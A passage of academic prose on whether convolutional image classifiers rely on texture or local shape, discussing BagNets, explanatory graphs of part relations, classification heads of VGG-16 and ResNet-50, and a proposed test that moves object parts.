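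Burgert, Stoll and colleagues dispute this conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). They object to tests in which shape and texture point to different classes, such as an image with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. Such a test shows which cue has more influence when the two conflict, but not how well the network would do without one of them. They instead suppressed shape, texture or colour in turn and measured how much worse people and networks performed. Convolutional networks relied mainly on local shape, but this reliance was much weaker with modern training methods or newer designs such as ConvNeXt and vision transformers. Networks for medical images depended more on colour, and networks for satellite and aerial images depended more on texture.

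The newer account fits BagNets at least as well as the older one. A patch of 33×33 pixels can contain an eye or the rim of a wheel, so success with small patches doesn't show that the networks relied on texture. The newer account also fits the many filters that respond to parts. Neither result suggests that older networks depended much on how distant parts were arranged, but the results for newer designs are a reason not to generalize from older networks to all networks.

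A stable edge in the explanatory graph, which records the displacement between two patterns, may describe the animal better than it describes the network's decision. A horse's ear and face keep their relative positions in photographs whether or not the network uses those positions. In a BagNet, moving the ear to the other side of the picture would leave the class score almost unchanged, yet a graph fitted to ordinary photographs could still link the ear and face patterns. By contrast, the positions in a filter's weight grid are part of the network's computation, because the network multiplies the responses by those weights.

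The classification head also limits which displacements of parts can affect the class scores. VGG-16's head can respond to arrangements of parts that no convolutional filter has detected, but ResNet-50's can't, because average pooling discards the positions of features before they reach it.

Researchers could test an edge between two parts by moving one part while keeping both visible, and measuring the class score. Cutting and pasting leaves seams that may affect the network just as masks do, so the comparison image should have the same seams but with both parts moved together. If the score falls only when the parts' relative position changes, the network uses the relation that the edge records.
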